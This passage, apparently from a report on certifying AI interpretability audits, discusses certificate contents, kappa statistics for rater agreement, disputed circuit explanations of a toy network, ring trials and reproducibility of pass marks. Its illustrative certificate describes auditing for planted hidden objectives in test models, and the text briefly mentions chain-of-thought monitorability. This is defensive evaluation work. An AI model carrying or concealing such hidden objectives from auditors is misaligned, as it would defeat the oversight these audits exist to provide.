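Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could file a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour enclave audit, giving the probe's AUROC, the patching effect and a hash. Those three entries would not be enough. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods, and Transluce plans to report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The entries below are illustrative:

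| The certificate states | Letters to salaried applicants | Search for hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and system | No missing factor lowered the score more than a listed one; version 4.2, with hash | The search finds planted objectives in test models and none in this release; hash |
| Access, and any requests refused | Black-box, none refused | De facto white-box; the developer refused access to the training data |
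| Time spent and who paid | Three weeks, paid by the bank | Four months, paid by a public fund |
| Whose code and data | Bank's code rerun, then the laboratory's own code on new applications | Developer's search, on test models that the laboratory trained |
| Result, including failures | 978 of 1,000 on the rerun, 971 of 1,000 on new letters | 23 of 40 planted objectives found, 2 false alarms in 40 clean models |
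| Redactions | None | Two, neither affecting the count |
| What it does not cover | Self-employed applicants, fairness | Objectives unlike the planted ones |
| When it lapses | Retraining, new letter software, or after 12 months | Any further training or new tools |

On these figures, the certification body should grant the first certificate but refuse the second, because the search found only 58% of the planted objectives and the pass mark is 90%. The laboratory should still publish its report on the search, because someone deciding whether to release the model can use the measured failure rate.

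## How far scores agree across organisations, vendors and regulators

A second certification body could read the bank's and the developer's files and reach the opposite decisions. Its assessors might apply the ladder more strictly to the refusal letters, or its laboratory might repeat the search for planted objectives and find 37 of the 40 instead of 23. A regulator abroad might accept every figure and still ask for evidence about something else. Clearer wording can help assessors agree, and a tighter procedure can do the same for laboratories, but neither changes what a foreign law requires.

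### Two people reading the same file

Two assessors will agree on some files by luck, especially if most files deserve the same level. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the assessors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose both give level 2 to 80% of files and level 3 to the rest. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of files. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

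Plain kappa treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as no better than one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises large gaps more, usually by squaring them:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) published both versions for a readiness scale. The paper rates twenty methods of governing AI models while they are in use, from 1 (currently deployable) to 4 (speculative). A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, graded seven of these methods, chosen at random, without seeing Ansari's ratings.

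| Mechanism | Ansari | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast users can send requests | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering of outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Accounting for memory and reasoning tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Secure hardware that attests which model ran | 2 | 2 |
| Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an output | 3 | 3 |
| Cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls | 1 | 2 |
| Chain-of-thought monitorability | 1 | 2 |

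The raters agreed on five of seven items, or 71%. Chance would give (5 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ 49 = 39%, so kappa is 0.53. The average squared gap between ratings is 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29, and chance would give 1.10, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.29 ÷ 1.10 = 0.74. A common scale labels 0.53 "moderate" and 0.74 "substantial". Ansari chose the weighting in advance and reports both figures, but the abstract includes only 0.74.

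Seven items are too few to support either label. If the raters had also agreed about signing tool calls, weighted kappa would have been 0.87. If they had disagreed about request limits as well, it would have been 0.62. The cryptographic proofs affect weighted kappa most, because they are the only item that either rater placed at level 3. Without that easy agreement, weighted kappa falls to 0.33. A 95% confidence interval for the raters' underlying rate of agreement runs from 29% to 96%. At similar rates of agreement, estimating unweighted kappa to within 0.1 would take about 200 items.

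The weighting can also hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose one assessor gives ten claims two 2s, three 3s, three 4s and two 5s, and a stricter colleague rates every claim one level lower. They never agree, and plain kappa is −0.27, but weighted kappa is 0.68, which still counts as "substantial". This would be acceptable if the levels only guided further research. If a bank needs level 3 to send letters without a manual check, however, a one-level difference can change the decision. A certification body should therefore publish how often its assessors disagree about whether a claim reaches the required level, along with a table of the ratings. Ansari's paper gives enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the ratings and recalculate all the figures.

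The reasons for the two disagreements are more informative than the coefficient. Two of the four vendors that Ansari studied already sign part of what an agent does. Ansari thought this was enough for level 1, but the second rater wanted the complete chain, from reasoning to tool call, in production. On chain of thought, Ansari rated only whether vendors show the model's reasoning, while the second rater also considered whether anyone can trust it. A clearer scale would have had separate items for these two questions. The illustrative ladder has the same weakness wherever an assessor could confuse having a held-out test with having a good one.

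Ansari kept the original ratings because the agreed procedure was to revisit a rating only when the two raters differed by more than one step. The paper's main finding is that 15 of the 20 mechanisms have parts in commercial use. The sample included five mechanisms with that rating, and the second rater disputed two of them, so the count may depend heavily on where a rater sets the threshold. The check was also easier than judging a real evidence file, since the second rater worked from descriptions that Ansari had written. Two assessors who had to gather and select the evidence themselves would probably agree less.

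Larger readiness reviews often publish only the ratings that remain after discussion. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) assigned technology readiness levels to 239 studies. Two reviewers rated each study independently, discussed their differences and referred any they could not resolve to a senior colleague. When a study gave too little detail to decide between neighbouring levels, they chose the lower one. This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but the resulting distribution does not show how often the reviewers initially disagreed. Because 65.7% of studies were placed at level 4, two people who each assigned that level at random at the same rate would agree on it for about 43% of studies.

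People can disagree about what an explanation means as well as what score it deserves. Barez and colleagues propose asking several people to interpret the same explanation and using kappa to measure their agreement here too. A bank could give two loan officers the same attribution chart and ask which factor the applicant should address first. If the officers often differ, the chart is a poor basis for a letter to the applicant, even if its numbers are faithful to the model. The moderate kappa of 0.56 between the two humans who judged a model's security analyses suggests that even technical reviewers may not agree closely.

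### Three explanations of one small network

Laboratories can also obtain similar measurements and draw opposite conclusions. Lan and colleagues argue for auditing by citing circuit studies that contradict each other. These studies are the clearest case because the network was tiny and the researchers could test it on every possible input.

The network's task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, which can be arranged in 120 ways. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order. The trained networks do this correctly for essentially all 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, but how they do it is disputed.

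Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement in such a way that multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with every possible answer. Chughtai and colleagues offered four pieces of evidence:

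- Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores.
- The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of numbers from the same two families of matrices.
- The researchers could extract the product matrices from the hidden layer.
- Removing the parts that the theory called essential ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

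Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that puts a particular object in a particular place. Each neuron helps establish whether the answer belongs to a certain coset, and enough of these clues identify the answer. In 228 networks trained on either five or six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons showed at least some of this sorting. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

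Stander and colleagues then tested their theory by altering the mechanism. Each neuron adds a signal from the left input to one from the right, and under their theory the two must cancel for certain pairs of inputs. Reversing the sign of both signals should therefore do no harm, while reversing only one should severely reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They also found that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted their own theory equally well. They could not replicate the rest, including the matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

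Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, twenty months after the first paper. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and found in all of them the patterns that both teams had reported in individual neurons. Neither team had worked out how the neurons fit together. The weights of each group of neurons come from a small set of vectors, and applying a rearrangement only changes the order of the vectors in that set. This structure explains both the matrix patterns and the sorting.

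Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn each one into a proof of the network's accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each question, calculate how far the right answer beats the runner-up in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the questions on which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

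A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy and take less work than trying every question. Wu and colleagues' new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every question. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. The new explanation failed for roughly half the networks, many of which turned out to have a different structure, so it only partly reconciles the coset and matrix explanations.

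The most worrying result for certification comes from the sign-reversal experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. An outside laboratory that reran those tests would have confirmed the figures and might also have approved the explanation. On the illustrative ladder, the claim that "reversing one signal destroys accuracy" could deserve level 4 even if the claim that "the network computes with cosets" did not.

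Failing the proof test is weaker evidence than passing it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to decide how to translate an informal explanation into a program. The coset account scored 0% even though it identified something real. Later papers may also leave out the conflict. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) cites the three papers together as showing that the mathematics of matrix representations is useful for describing such circuits. This is fair, but someone who read only that citation would not learn that the authors had disagreed.

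### Ring trials and proficiency tests

Chemists, hospitals and engineers have long used ring trials to find out how much a result depends on the laboratory. An organiser sends identical samples to many competent laboratories, which all follow the same written method and measure each sample several times. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates two kinds of variation in the results. Repeatability is how closely one laboratory's results agree when it repeats the measurement under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the laboratory, staff and equipment all change.

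A ring trial evaluates the method. Proficiency testing uses a similar exchange of samples to evaluate the laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets out requirements for the organisations that run it. The organiser compares each laboratory's result, *x*, with an assigned value, *X*:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) ÷ *σ*

*σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory must investigate if its *z* is below −3 or above 3. If the assigned value for a circuit were 0.80 and *σ* were 0.085, a laboratory that reported 0.60 would have a *z* of −2.4, which is a warning.

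Nobody appears to have published an interlaboratory trial of an interpretability method. The closest substitutes are shared benchmarks. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, runs researchers' uploaded code on hidden test data with known correct explanations. The scores are comparable because one operator does all the measuring, so they don't show how much results would differ if a bank, a vendor and a regulator each ran the test themselves. Mahale's experiment on GPT-2 small, in which one researcher worked through thousands of defensible analyses, gives some idea of how large those differences could be.

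Comparing laboratories would be easier for interpretability than for many other subjects, because every laboratory can receive an exact copy of a model and the same prompts, whereas a blood sample degrades in the post. The laboratories must also use the same cases, because a model can perform differently on different people. Souei and colleagues report that models predicting the outcome of brain surgery scored 0.87–0.88 at the hospitals that built them and 0.76–0.77 elsewhere, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It would be a mistake to count a drop like this as disagreement between laboratories, because it comes from the model and its patients.

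The assigned value is harder to provide. Organisers in other fields sometimes use the average of the participants' results, but laboratories that all use the same popular toolkit could share an error and all pass. Organisers of a trial of circuit methods should therefore include networks built to have a known mechanism. They should also ask each laboratory to state its conclusion in words, because a trial of the rearrangement network that collected only numbers might have found excellent agreement.

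### What the spread does to a pass mark

Suppose a ring trial measures the necessity of the developer's 40-head malware circuit, the share of refusals that disappears when someone removes it. All the figures here are invented. Repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.03, because of random seeds and samples of prompts. The laboratories' own averages differ by a further 0.08, because the written method leaves some choices open, such as how to select the harmless requests that supply the replacement activations. Independent sources of variation add as squares:

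combined standard deviation = √(0.03² + 0.08²) = 0.085

The reproducibility limit is the largest difference that two laboratories should normally get when they each measure the same thing once. It is about 2.8 times the combined standard deviation, or about 0.24 here. The multiple is 2.8 because the difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of either result, and 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero.

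If one laboratory reports 0.70 and another 0.85, the difference of 0.15 is well inside the limit, and the two results could easily describe the same circuit. But with a pass mark of 0.75, only the second would pass. A circuit that averaged 0.78 across all competent laboratories would pass in only 64% of them, and two laboratories picked at random would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time.

A buyer comparing two vendors should therefore have one laboratory test both products. Within a single laboratory the corresponding limit is only 2.8 × 0.03 = 0.08, so a difference of 0.15 would probably be real. This assumes that the laboratory's way of testing affects both scores equally, which may not be true if the products work very differently.

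The certification body could also demand a margin above the pass mark. The table shows the score needed for 95% confidence that the average across laboratories is at least 0.75:

| Test | Standard deviation of the result | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one run | 0.085 | 0.89 |
| One laboratory, average of 25 runs | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| Four laboratories, one run each | 0.043 | 0.82 |
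| Nine laboratories, one run each | 0.028 | 0.80 |

Rerunning the test in the same laboratory barely reduces the uncertainty in a score, because most of the variation comes from differences between laboratories. A developer who reports a very stable score after 25 runs has shown repeatability, but not reproducibility across laboratories. Specifying the method in more detail would reduce the spread more cheaply than hiring nine laboratories, but the score would then apply only to the choices specified. For example, if all the laboratories use the same replacement activations, their agreement is no evidence that another defensible choice would give a similar result.

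Agreement is easier to reach on the bank's letters, because the test involves few choices once the claim sheet has fixed the reference group, and anyone can count the failures. In the illustrative certificate, the laboratory's two results are 978 and 971 letters out of 1,000. Random sampling alone would allow a difference of about 14, so the difference of 7 means the results agree.

### Scores from different methods

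Even perfectly reproducible scores may not be comparable with each other. Suppose four vendors each report 0.80:

| Score of 0.80 | What it means | Score for a useless result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation for an attribution method | The ranking of inputs largely matches the effects of changing them | 0 |
| Necessity of a circuit | Removing the circuit removes 80% of the behaviour | About the score of a random circuit |
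| AUROC of a probe | The probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 80% of the time | 0.5 |
| Kappa between two readers | The readers agree far more often than chance | 0 |

Rescaling the probe's score so that guessing scores 0 would give it the same end points as the rank correlation, but the two would still measure different properties. Attribution and circuit scores also measure different properties. For example, a loan model could have a well-understood circuit for assessing debt while its attribution scores misrank the reasons for a particular refusal.

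Barez and colleagues evaluate every method on the same five dimensions, but the measures differ from method to method. For completeness, they suggest loss recovery for a sparse autoencoder, the share of a behaviour's inputs covered for a circuit, and coverage of the target concepts for a probe. A table with one row per method and one column per dimension would therefore be misleading, because the scores in a column wouldn't be comparable. Some of the formulas can also give values above 1 or below 0, which makes averaging the scores even less meaningful. Barez and colleagues recommend normalised or rank-based measures when a method's importance scores and the real effects are on different scales. These measures help to check one method against its own interventions, but don't put two methods on a common scale.

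*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) sets a stricter condition for comparing explanations. The methods must have the same goal, such as explaining one decision, and there must be a suitable way to convert one method's output into the other's form. Someone must then choose a distance measure and decide how much difference to tolerate. Shapley values and image heatmaps can meet this condition, because an existing technique generates heatmaps from Shapley values. There is no obvious way to convert a list of reasons for one refusal into a circuit that operates across thousands of applications.

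Grading schemes can create the same confusion. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes five tiers for grading interpretation methods on fidelity, safety and utility, and comes closer to a readiness scale for interpretability than most earlier schemes. But its tiers apply to methods, while the illustrative ladder applies to claims. A vendor that used a top-tier method carelessly might have a claim at level 1, so the grades aren't interchangeable even though both scales have five steps.

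Organisations can still share much of what lies behind the scores:

| Part of the evidence | Can organisations share it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Models, prompts, code and raw scores | Yes | Supervised access to confidential parts |
| Reporting format | Yes | The same entries for access, settings, baselines and failures |
| Test sets and models with planted faults | Yes, for a time | Secret portions, and replacements when they leak |
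| Null checks | Yes, as pass or fail | Agreement on how far a result must worsen on a random model |
| Scores from one method | Within a fixed procedure | A ring trial that has measured the spread |
| One number for every method | No | |

Chughtai and colleagues helped to resolve the dispute about the rearrangement network by publishing their code and describing their set-up in detail, so later teams could build the same network and test the rival explanations on it. A common format would make such comparisons routine. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, MIAME, which lists the minimum that researchers must report about an experiment measuring the activity of many genes. With this information, others can interpret and compare the results, without MIAME prescribing what those results should be.

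Null checks suit a shared pass-or-fail test because each method is compared only with itself. An attribution method and a circuit method can both show that their results collapse on a network with random weights, even though their scores have different meanings. A pass has the same meaning everywhere, but it establishes very little, as earlier results on heatmaps showed.

### Regulators with different questions

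If the bank lends in both the United States and the EU, a letter that gives "missed payments and high debts" as the reasons for refusal could be accurate enough for Regulation B but leave out the AI system's role in the procedure, which Article 86 covers where it applies. A letter that says "you would have been approved with €5,000 more income" might help a European applicant understand the decision but omit the factors that lowered the score most, which Regulation B requires. The regulators' verdicts would differ because of their rules, not because of measurement error, so no ring trial could reconcile them.

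Regulators that disagree about how much risk is acceptable could still accept the same test data, as governments already do for chemicals. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which dates from 1981, a safety study done in one participating country is accepted in the others if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories. Each government then makes its own decision about the chemical, so one may ban a substance that another allows, even when both relied on the same study. The system saves companies from repeating tests.

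A similar arrangement for the bank would let American and European authorities rely on one laboratory's record of how the loan model responds when someone resets each factor. The Americans would use the record to check the reasons in the letter, and the Europeans would use it to check whether the explanation accurately describes the decision. Ansari argues that some technical evidence gains most of its value from such cooperation. A signed record of which model ran on a server is of little use abroad unless the foreign regulator trusts whoever vouches for the signature, and countries would have to work together to set up a shared certification authority.

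The chemicals system depends on regular inspections and on test guidelines that laboratories have tried out, and interpretability has neither. Recognising foreign reports before anyone has measured the spread between laboratories would also reward vendors for testing at several laboratories and submitting the best result. In the invented malware circuit example, a circuit that averages 0.70 should fail a pass mark of 0.75, but a developer that paid five laboratories and submitted only the best report would have about an 80% chance of passing. Regulators who accept each other's reports should therefore make developers register every test before it begins, and refuse any file that omits the result of a registered test.
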